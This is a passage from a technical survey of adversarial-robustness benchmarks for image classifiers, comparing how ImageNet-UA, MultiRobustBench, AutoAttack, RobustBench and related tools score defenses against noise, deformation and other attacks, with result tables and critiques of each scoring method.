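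Random choice did far better here than in Laidlaw's experiment, where its accuracy under stAdv was 1.2%. One likely reason is that Wang's team started from a robust network. They also adjusted the budgets of the non-noise attacks until that network's accuracy was between 20% and 60% under most of them. As a result, few attacks overwhelmed it at the start.

Before building CAS, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a noise-trained network on one attack type after another, for three epochs each, and recorded how every robustness score changed. Training on noise helped against most of the other attacks, but training on most of those tended to reduce robustness to noise. The sum of the gains and losses was slightly negative. The order of training may have affected individual results, since each round started from the previous round's network, but the asymmetry agrees with what Jordan's and Kang's groups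 had found with separately trained networks.

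## Benchmarks that withhold attack types from training

Li and colleagues kept deformations out of training for a single comparison. Two benchmarks build the split between training and test attacks into their rules. ImageNet-UA, with its smaller companion CIFAR-10-UA, has a fixed list of test attacks that developers may not train on. MultiRobustBench lets developers train on any attacks and records how much of the test each defense was trained on. Both benchmarks use white-box attacks, so their scores can't be compared with Li's, which come from oblivious attacks. On both, training on noise gives some protection against other attacks, but clearly less than training on those attacks.

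### Six test-only attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA to measure how well a defense handles attacks that its developers did not anticipate. An early version of the paper, with Kang as first author, withholds six attacks from training. A later version has nineteen attacks and scores defenses differently, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

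The six-attack version assumes that developers train on maximum-norm or L2 noise, as most do, and keeps these attacks for the test:

- L1 noise, the JPEG attack and the elastic deformation, which Kang's group also used in their transfer experiments
- fog and snow attacks, which add simulated weather and adjust it to fool the network
- Gabor noise, a pattern of small striped patches

Only the elastic attack deforms the picture. L1 noise is a linear attack in Li's sense, so the benchmark withholds particular attacks rather than a whole family. Each attack has six strengths and takes 200 gradient steps toward a randomly chosen wrong class. The main tests use 100 ImageNet classes because adversarial training on all of them takes too much computation. For CIFAR-10, the developers calibrated strengths for only three of the withheld attacks: L1 noise, JPEG and elastic.

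### Why the scores are ratios

The score for one attack is its UAR, short for unforeseen attack robustness:

UAR = 100 × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₆) / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆)

Here aₖ is the defense's accuracy under the attack at strength k, and rₖ is a reference accuracy, which Kang's group measured by training networks of a fixed architecture on the same attack and testing them at the same strength. A UAR of 100 means that the defense did as well as networks trained directly on the attack. The overall score is the mean UAR over the six withheld attacks.

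The reference accuracies show why the division is needed. On the 100 ImageNet classes they are, in percent:

| Attack | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |

A defense that averages 40% accuracy over the six strengths of each attack would have a UAR of 67 for JPEG but only 53 for fog. The same accuracy is a better result against JPEG because a network trained on the JPEG attack itself averages only 59%, while one trained on fog averages 75%. The ratio also puts accuracy against noise and deformation attacks on a common scale, as a share of what direct training can achieve.

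The formula adds up accuracies before dividing, so mild attacks account for most of the score. The three weakest JPEG strengths make up 69% of the reference sum, so a defense that matched the reference on those three and failed completely on the other three would still get a UAR of 69.

### More noise training, less robustness to other attacks

The table gives ResNet-50 results on the 100 ImageNet classes, from the six-attack version. Budgets are in steps of 1/255. An L2 budget of 2,400, spread evenly, would change each color value in a 224×224-pixel image by about six steps.

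| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, max-norm noise | UAR, L2 noise | Mean UAR, withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Max-norm, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| Max-norm, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| Max-norm, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| Max-norm, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
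| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| Both, ε = 8 and 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| Both, ε = 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

When the budget of the maximum-norm training attack grows from 8 to 16, UAR on that attack rises from 82.6 to 89.1, while the mean on the withheld attacks falls from 42.2 to 37.5. A developer who tested only on the training attack would choose the larger budget, despite the weaker average result on the withheld attacks.

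The larger budget also lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points, but this does not explain the fall, even though a classifier that gets more clean pictures wrong usually gets more attacked ones wrong too. Doubling the L2 budget from 1,200 to 2,400 lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points but raises the mean on withheld attacks by 3.9. The early version of the paper instead concludes that strong maximum-norm training fits that one kind of noise too closely.

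L2 training reaches a mean UAR of 50.7, the best result from training on one attack. It improves on ordinary training against every withheld attack except fog. Training on both kinds of noise with the max strategy takes twice the computation and reaches 50.9, but the resulting network is 8.4 points less accurate on clean images than the L2 network with a budget of 2,400. Both means are far below the best UAR against each single attack, which is always above 80 and often above 90.

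Adding deformations to training did not close the gap. When Kang's group trained a network on maximum-norm noise (ε = 16) and a strong elastic attack together, it had a UAR of 69 on noise and 43 on elastic deformation. Separate networks trained on each attack at the same budgets scored 89 and 91, respectively. This loss is larger than most in the CIFAR-10 experiments with joint training.

Some networks improved without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised the mean UAR of a standard ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. The new UAR is still less than half the score from L2 training.

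### The version with nineteen attacks

The later version, which also appeared under the title *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them designed by Kaufmann and colleagues. Eight attacks form the test, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defenses. Four of the test attacks carry over from the earlier list: elastic, JPEG, snow and Gabor. Of the four new attacks, wood overlays rings like those in timber, glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bars, kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and pixel makes the picture look coarser.

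The rules require defenders to let the attacker compute gradients. Every attack uses a function that turns the original picture and a list of hidden settings into an attacked picture. PGD then searches for the settings within the budget that do the most harm. In the snow attack, for example, the settings control how bright each snowflake is.

The new score, UA2, is the plain average of the accuracies under the eight attacks at medium strength, with no division by a reference.

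| | Six-attack version | Nineteen-attack version |
|---|---|---|
| Main test pictures | 100 ImageNet classes | All 1,000 classes |
| Withheld test attacks | 6 | 8 |
| Strengths | 6, combined in one score | 3, with a separate score for each |
| Score | Mean of ratios to a reference | Mean accuracy |
| ResNet-50, max-norm training, ε = 8/255 | 42.2 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, best L2 training | 50.7 | 13.9 |

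The scores fell although the networks had not become weaker. Part of the drop comes from using ten times as many classes, but even on 100 classes, maximum-norm training at 8/255 scores 17.5 on the later version, compared with 42.2 on the earlier one. L2 training at 4,800/255 scores 25.0, compared with 50.5. Any citation of an "ImageNet-UA score" therefore needs to include the version.

Without the reference, nobody has to train a network on each attack first, so Kaufmann's team could score many existing networks. But a hard attack now pulls down every network's average, which is the problem the ratio was meant to solve. The team checked with human raters that pictures remain recognizable at medium strength. On average, the raters labelled 91.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. Glitch was the exception, with 80.2% labelled correctly.

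The next table shows accuracy in percent on all 1,000 classes. Two of its networks, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2-large, had no adversarial training but learned from very large image collections.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, max-norm 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 | ViT-base, max-norm 4/255 | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 86.1 |
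| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 26.3 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 47.2 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
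| Mean of the eight attacks (UA2) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 25.8 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline because it beats maximum-norm training by 3.9 points. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, without which the L2 network averages 10.2% and the maximum-norm network 10.4%. Under the elastic deformation they score 11.9% and 11.8%. This table therefore gives the recommendation little support. It may well be right, though, since L2 training also did better in the six-attack version, and Laidlaw's group found that it carried over better to stAdv.

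DINOv2 has the highest score on the benchmark, but its accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly fell as the noise budget grew, from 16.7% at 2/255 to 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. This suggests that the attack was failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Stronger attacks from the AutoAttack suite lowered accuracy to 0.0% at all three budgets. The benchmark's own attacks rely on the same PGD procedure, so its score may also overstate DINOv2's robustness.

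On CIFAR-10-UA, the measured benefit of training on several kinds of noise depends heavily on the baseline. The paper reports that MNG, which trains jointly on several kinds of noise, scored 51.1, compared with 21.4 for the "best" noise-trained baseline. But another baseline in its appendix scored 39.8, and an L2-trained network in a different experiment in the paper scored 45.8. Networks of the same architecture that trained on one kind of noise, with a thousand times as many images, made by a diffusion model, scored 51.2 and 51.5. Training on several kinds of noise therefore helped by much less than 30 points, and extra images helped as much.

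### Knowledge sets

ImageNet-UA applies the same rule to every defense. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework that also covers defenses trained on some or all of the test attacks. It describes the test as a game with two sets of attacks. K contains every attack that can occur in the test, and the knowledge set, K_learner, contains the attacks that developers may use information about when they build the defense.

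An attack here is a "perturbation function". For each picture x, let C(x) be the set of changed pictures that the attacker may use. The perturbation function returns the member of C(x) that gives the defended classifier the highest loss. The relation between the two sets gives three settings:

- Full knowledge: K_learner and K are the same.
- Partial knowledge: they overlap but differ.
- No knowledge: they have nothing in common.

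Training and testing on both maximum-norm noise and stAdv is the full-knowledge setting. Training on the noise alone is partial knowledge if the test includes both attacks, and no knowledge if it includes only stAdv.

The definition covers any use of an attack to select the model. If a developer never trains on stAdv but keeps the version of the network that did best under stAdv, then stAdv is in the knowledge set. An attack's strength matters too. In an example from Dai's group, a defender knows L2 changes up to 0.50 and then faces changes up to 0.51, which already counts as a mismatch.

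### The competitiveness ratio

MultiRobustBench also compares each defense with direct training on the attack, but it divides at every strength separately. If a is the defense's accuracy under one attack at one strength, and a* is the reference accuracy, the ratio for that setting is

100 × a / a*

The average competitiveness ratio is the mean of these values over all settings, and the worst-case ratio is the lowest. For a*, the developers used ResNet-18 networks trained on the attack in question and averaged the results over three runs.

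Suppose there are two attacks, with reference accuracies of 80% and 10%.

| Defense | Accuracy, weak attack | Accuracy, strong attack | Mean accuracy | Average ratio | Worst-case ratio | Ratio of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 9% | 24.5% | 70 | 50 | 54 |
| B | 72% | 3% | 37.5% | 60 | 30 | 83 |

Defense A scores higher on both of MultiRobustBench's measures because its accuracy under the strong attack is close to the reference. Defense B scores higher on mean accuracy and on the ratio of sums, which UAR uses to combine accuracies across different strengths of one attack.

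Dai and colleagues object that the mean UAR gives each attack type equal weight, whatever its difficulty, but this criticism seems overstated. Each UAR is already relative to what direct training achieves, and MultiRobustBench also weights its attack types equally, since each has the same number of strengths. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat strong attacks. Settings with low reference accuracy barely affect UAR, but they count as much as any other in the competitiveness ratio. If the reference is 1.1%, as it is for the strongest JPEG attack in ImageNet-UA, a defense with 2.2% accuracy would get a ratio of 200.

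### Sixteen models and 180 attacks

The benchmark has nine attack types: L1, L2 and maximum-norm noise, stAdv, an elastic deformation, two JPEG attacks, a recoloring attack, and an attack limited by LPIPS, the distance that PAT uses. Each type has 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. Dai's group ran them on 16 published CIFAR-10 models. The table shows the top three models in each of the two rankings.

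| Ranking | Defense | Training attacks | Clean accuracy (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | MNG with extra data | L1, L2 and max-norm noise | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average | L2 training with a million synthetic pictures | L2 noise | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average | MNG | L1, L2 and max-norm noise | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | PAT with variation regularization | LPIPS | 72.47 | 3.30 |
| Worst case | PAT | LPIPS | 71.58 | 3.04 |
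| Worst case | Manifold regularization | None | 72.14 | 2.47 |

Variation regularization penalizes differences between the class scores of any two attacked versions of an image. Manifold regularization uses only random changes and is designed to keep them from altering the network's internal activity.

The average scores are fairly good. The L2-trained model in second place was trained on only four of the 180 attacks, counting each strength separately, yet averaged almost two thirds of the reference accuracy. The worst-case scores, however, are terrible. A ratio of 3.30 means at most 3.3% accuracy under the most damaging attack, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. An attacker who could pick the best attack for each picture might lower accuracy further, because the ratio uses the lowest of 180 accuracies, each measured over the whole test set.

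Deformations were generally the hardest attacks. The best average ratio on the elastic attack was 38.48, from a network trained on maximum-norm noise with extra data, and the best on stAdv was 50.35, from PAT. Neither model ranked in the top three on average. None of the 16 models had trained directly on a deformation. The scores are relative to direct training, so these results can't be due only to stAdv and elastic being strong attacks in general. Experiments by Jordan's and Laidlaw's groups also found poor transfer from noise to stAdv.

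Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio of a PAT-trained ResNet-18 to 69.14, which they call the best result so far. But these experiments used weaker noise attacks than the leaderboard, and they say the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The extra images mainly helped against noise, JPEG and LPIPS attacks, while the worst-case ratios for stAdv and recoloring dropped significantly.

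Smaller networks generally had higher ratios than larger ones, and Dai's group suggests that larger networks overfit to the training attacks. Kaufmann's team found the opposite on ImageNet-UA, where ConvNeXt-V2's score rose from 9.8 to 19.1 as the network grew from 29 to 198 million parameters. Those networks had no adversarial training, so they had no training attack to overfit to.

The benchmark covers only CIFAR-10 because of its running time. Testing one model means measuring its accuracy at 180 settings, which the developers found too slow for large networks or a dataset as large as ImageNet. They save some computation by using a binary search to find the weakest attack strength that fools the model on each image. The references add to the running time because they require training three networks on each attack. ImageNet-UA avoided this extra computation first by using 100 classes and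 later by dropping the references.

To be included, a model must always give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients and run no optimization while classifying. These conditions exclude BaRT, the other random defenses and diffusion purifiers. HGD and the defense transformer are also not among the 16 models, although the conditions allow them.

### Where training on linear attacks fits

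Li's CIFAR-10 protocol tests HGD and the defense transformer under partial knowledge, because the test includes the training noise and adds the displacements of stAdv and ADef. Random transformations and the cropping ensemble do not learn from attacks, so they belong under no knowledge. Li's table therefore compares defenses from two different settings.

The definitions don't fit Li's tests perfectly. A perturbation function searches for the highest loss of the defended model, but Li's attacks were oblivious and raised the loss of the undefended model. DeepFool and CW also have no set C(x) until someone chooses a maximum perturbation size.

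Training on FGSM alone is harder to classify. For ImageNet, Li's group trained on FGSM and tested on PGD-100 and stAdv. If each algorithm counts as a separate attack, the training and test sets don't overlap, so this setup would count as no knowledge of the test attacks.

Dai's definition is based on the set of allowed changes. FGSM and PGD with the same budget ε share the same set, which contains every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original. Both approximate the same perturbation function, FGSM crudely and PGD thoroughly. On this reading, training on FGSM already uses the set that PGD searches, so if the budgets match, Li's ImageNet test counts as partial knowledge. It would count as full knowledge if it consisted of PGD alone.

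Full knowledge in this sense guarantees very little. Wong's FGSM-trained classifier, for example, collapsed under PGD. Results from Kaufmann and colleagues also show how much the search matters. With random settings for the benchmark's attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 55.2%, and an L2-trained one 43.2%. When PGD chose the settings, the ordinary model scored 1.6% and the L2-trained one 13.9%, reversing their order even though the kinds of change were the same.

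Defining attacks by their algorithm causes the opposite problem, because it can count very different attacks as the same. All eight test attacks in the later ImageNet-UA use PGD to find their settings, so a classifier trained on PGD noise would count as having seen all of them, including snow and wood. The set of allowed changes is the better basis for deciding what a test withholds, but a paper also needs to name the training algorithm, because a weak one may leave most of a "known" set unexplored.

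### Public attacks, chosen attacks and reference networks

An attack is no longer unforeseen once its code is public. Developers can test many versions of a defense on it and publish the best one, even if they never train on it. This breaks the rule as Dai's group defines it, but outsiders can't check whether developers have followed it. In the 2017 contest, independent teams wrote attacks that the defenders had not seen. These were closer to truly unforeseen attacks, but such a contest is hard to repeat for each new paper.

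The separation between test and tuning attacks can also be incomplete. The eleven tuning attacks in the later ImageNet-UA include whirlpool, which twists parts of the picture, and Klotski, which shifts blocks of it. A developer may tune a defense on both and then test it on the elastic attack, which also displaces pixels. Fog was a withheld test attack in the early version but a tuning attack in the later one, so a defense tuned under the later rules could violate the earlier ones.

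The choice of test attacks affects the ranking, as the JPEG attack did for L2 training. In MultiRobustBench, five of the nine attack types add noise to the pixels or to the numbers in a JPEG file, and only two deform the picture. This favors MNG and other defenses trained on noise. With more deformations in the list, PAT might have ranked higher on average. No list of unforeseen attacks is neutral, so an average over one always partly reflects what the people who chose the attacks consider likely.

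Scores that use a reference also depend on how well the reference network was trained. If a better training method for elastic deformations raised the reference from 40% to 60%, every defense's elastic ratio would fall by a third, even though the defenses had not changed. The ranking also depends on how the ratio is calculated. In an alternative version of the worst-case score, Dai's group divided the lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, and the same three models ranked highest but in reverse order.

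The stability constant, another score in MultiRobustBench, also has this weakness. It is calculated from pairs of a known attack and a test attack that are about equally hard for the reference networks, by dividing the difference in the defense's accuracy by the difference in difficulty. When two attacks are almost equally hard, the divisor is close to zero, so an ordinary gap in accuracy can produce a huge number. The published values range from 1.75 to 5,823.

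### Adding new attacks after deployment

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, build on both benchmarks but let the knowledge set grow over time. In their scenario, a company trains a classifier on known noise attacks and deploys it. Later, a research group publishes a new attack such as stAdv. The company then has a grace period to update the classifier without losing its robustness to the old attacks. The classifier should be somewhat robust to the new attack from the start, and more robust after the grace period.

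Retraining on every known attack is slow, so the paper fine-tunes the existing network, with ten passes through the training set instead of a hundred. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone makes the network lose robustness to the earlier ones. To limit this, the paper uses a bound on the gap between the losses under two attacks:

loss₁ − loss₂ ≤ M · (d₁ + d₂) + D

Here d₁ and d₂ are the largest distances each attack can move the network's logits, averaged over the pictures. M limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and D allows for the limited number of pictures. If neither attack can move the logits far, the two losses must be close. The method adds a penalty on this distance, both in the initial training and in each update. The penalty needs only the attacks known at the time, so it can also help against later ones.

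The penalty raised worst-case accuracy by 5.48 points on a sequence of L2 noise, stAdv and recoloring attacks. The experiments cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, with twelve attack types. Eight of these are the test attacks of the later ImageNet-UA, and the paper also uses them for fine-tuning. That suits the paper's purpose, but ImageNet-UA can no longer test how well a network fine-tuned on these attacks defends against unforeseen ones.

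The main comparison for TaFD, the 2026 method with separate experts for different attacks, again gave defenses full knowledge of the test attacks. Xie and colleagues also report that MNG, the leader of MultiRobustBench's average ranking, kept 30.3% accuracy under the colour attack but only 4.7% under maximum-norm noise after joint training on noise and colour attacks on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy under noise was more than 20 points below that of a network trained on that noise alone. RAMP, another method for joint training, had the opposite problem, with 25.5% under noise and 2.9% under the colour attack. TaFD scored 13.6% under noise and 37.4% under the colour attack. MNG's high rank on MultiRobustBench came from training on three kinds of noise, and evidently doesn't carry over to every other set of training attacks.

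## Common attack suites and public leaderboards

ImageNet-UA and MultiRobustBench control or record which attacks a defense has trained on. A more common approach does not restrict training and runs the same strong attacks on every trained network. For a single type of noise at a single budget, this approach has exposed many inflated scores and produced a fairly trustworthy ranking. It does not test deformations, and it excludes many of the defenses that clean or alter the image before classifying it.

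### DeepSec

In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DeepSec, a platform that reimplemented many attacks and defenses so they could all run in the same tests. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, found errors in DeepSec's design and code and advised readers to ignore its general conclusions.

DeepSec used oblivious attacks, as Li's group later did, but its developers described the test as white-box. Carlini grants that it might still be interesting to know whether such attacks transfer to defended networks.

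Several of the attacks also didn't work properly. DeepSec's FGSM fooled its handwritten-digit network on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same network on 66%. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the published differences between attacks could have been due to chance. DeepSec's version of Mądry's adversarial training included clean images in the training data, used a small network and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. It performed worse than a weaker form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

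DeepSec then averaged the results over attacks in different norms. Carlini points out that this average assumes an attacker who picks the maximum norm 50% of the time, L2 45% and L0 5%, and then picks an attack in that norm at random.

DeepSec also made the mistake of attacking the defended networks only with pictures that had already fooled the undefended one. A one-step attack aimed at the least likely class had fooled the undefended network on 134 of 1,000 pictures, and 39% of those, about 52, also fooled the network with Mądry's training. The iterative version had fooled the undefended network on all 1,000 pictures, and 163 of them (16.3%) also fooled the network with Mądry's training. The percentages make the one-step attack look more than twice as strong, although the iterative attack had about three times as many known successes against the defended network.

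### Curves instead of single scores

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested defenses with their original code and trained weights to avoid faulty reimplementations. They ran 15 attacks on 16 networks, two of them undefended, and adapted the white-box attacks to defenses that blocked or randomized the gradient. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget, and separately against the number of attack steps or queries, so a conventional score is a single point on one of these curves.

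The ranking of two defenses can change with the perturbation budget. Under white-box attacks, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, was more accurate than Mądry's PGD training at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one setting cannot show that one defense is better than another. This reversal has little practical importance, because both networks were trained for a budget of 8/255, and the larger test budget is almost five times that.

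Changing the attack at a fixed budget made more difference. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SPSA and NATTACK use only the network's output probabilities. ADP is a group of networks trained to make different predictions, and RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions.

| Defense | FGSM | I-FGSM | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 56.0 | 48.3 | 61.1 | 48.6 |
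| TRADES | 60.9 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 55.8 |
| ADP | 56.0 | 12.2 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| RSE | 29.0 | 23.5 | 78.7 | 48.6 |

ADP ties with PGD training under FGSM but trails it by 36 points under I-FGSM. RSE beats every other defense under SPSA. SPSA estimates the gradient from small differences in the outputs, and RSE's noise obscures those differences. RSE loses its lead under NATTACK, which doesn't estimate the gradient.

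Feature denoising did best of eight networks tested on ImageNet under white-box attacks. This result independently supports the defense, whose white-box scores had come mainly from its own developers.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Plotting a curve doesn't help if the attack is weak, and a researcher who chooses the attack's settings can make it weak by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, a suite whose settings are the same for every network. It has four parts:

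- APGD, a version of PGD, with the usual classification loss
- APGD with a new loss, run once toward each of the nine most likely wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and the first three take 100 steps per run. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so AutoAttack measures worst-case accuracy across them.

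Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best choice varies between networks. APGD starts with long steps to explore the whole range the budget allows, then shortens them to refine the result. The first steps are twice the budget, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks whether to halve the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image found so far.

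The new loss deals with a weakness in the usual one. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 10, 7 and 4, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 95%, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 would not change any of the network's answers, but it would push the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the computer would round the gradient to zero. PGD would then stop working, even though the network would be no more robust.

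Croce and Hein instead use a ratio of differences between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of all. In the example this gives −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the result is still −0.5. The value becomes positive only when a wrong class takes the lead. (AutoAttack uses a close relative of this formula that aims at a chosen class.)

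One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the usual loss and 0.00% with the new one. Other networks resist the gradient attacks but fail under Square Attack, so the suite needs attacks that work in different ways.

### Published scores that fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, at budgets of 8/255 or very slightly less.

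| Defense | Clean | Published score | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's PGD training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| Wong's FGSM training | 83.34 | 46.06 | 43.21 |
| Qin's local linearity regularization | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 |

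Adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training have published scores about 20 points higher than Mądry's method, but both score lower than it under AutoAttack. Someone relying on the published scores would therefore have chosen a weaker defense.

Qin's score was the exception, and it came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that score without being tuned to the defense. It also improved on Dong and colleagues' lowest white-box result for Mądry's training, which was 48.3%.

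Croce and Hein tested randomized defenses by averaging 20 gradients at each attack step. All nine tests gave lower scores than published, seven of them by more than 10 points. The score of one classifier, JEM-10, fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard. It uses a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking uses an L2 budget of 0.5, and other rankings cover everyday image corruptions, which involve no attacker.

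The rules exclude classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization while classifying. MultiRobustBench later used the same three conditions. Croce and colleagues argue that these features often make attacks fail without making the network more robust, and that each such defense needs its own attack. They preferred a reliable test to one open to everybody, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for these defenses appears.

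AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets all three conditions, so the leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defense. One column gives accuracy under AutoAttack and another gives the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reach, because an attacker with less information should not do better. K-winners-take-all, a network that passes on only its largest internal signals, prompted the warning. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

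These extra attacks have also mattered for high-ranking entries. Three of these entries add a component to a network that is already listed separately on the leaderboard. Two use MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a trained network's internal features, and the third adds a block based on differential equations. The scores are percentages from RobustBench.

| Added component | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
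|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Differential-equation block | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Under AutoAttack, each of the three components raised its network's score by between 1.0 and 4.7 points. Under better attacks, all three networks scored lower than the originals. For MeanSparse, the better attack was APGD with BPDA's approximate gradients. For the differential-equation block, it was enough to add attacks computed on the original network, without the block. These results remove the evidence that the components help, but they don't prove that the components do harm, since a new attack might also lower the original networks' scores.

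### The leading scores and what produced them

The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in April 2026 came from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Mądry's method was 79th of 99 entries, with 44.04% robust accuracy. For ImageNet at 4/255, *Adversarial Frontiers* gives AutoAttack results for ten robust networks on 1,000 images, and the highest is 53.9%. The networks were selected for testing attacks, so 53.9% is not necessarily the best ImageNet score.

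The leading CIFAR-10 network is very large and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists the architecture and notes the extra data, but ranks all the networks together. Network size and extra data explain much of the order. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* has four entries that each used one million synthetic images. They score 56.66%, 60.73%, 64.20% and 64.58%, from the smallest network to the largest.

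A few leaderboard entries are similar enough to compare their training methods. Two used the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture and 20 million synthetic images. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, which introduced a new loss function, scored 67.73%, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* scored 67.31%, so the new loss seems to add less than half a percentage point. The same loss scored only 57.09% on a network of similar size without the synthetic images, so the extra data made a far larger difference than the new loss.

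### Attack code, queries and budgets

AutoAttack has fixed settings, but researchers who use another attack have to choose both its settings and which implementation to run. AttackBench (Cinà et al.) compares 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. It counts every forward and backward pass, so no attack gains from hidden restarts, and it keeps the best image an attack finds even if later steps make it worse.

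AttackBench scores an attack by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, since a stronger attack lowers accuracy at smaller budgets. It compares this area with that of a reference curve, which uses the best result from any attack for each picture. For example, suppose a network has 90% clean accuracy and the reference curve reaches zero at a budget of 10. An attack that never worked would leave an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the reference curve has an area of 3 and an attack has an area of 4, the attack's score is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or about 83%.

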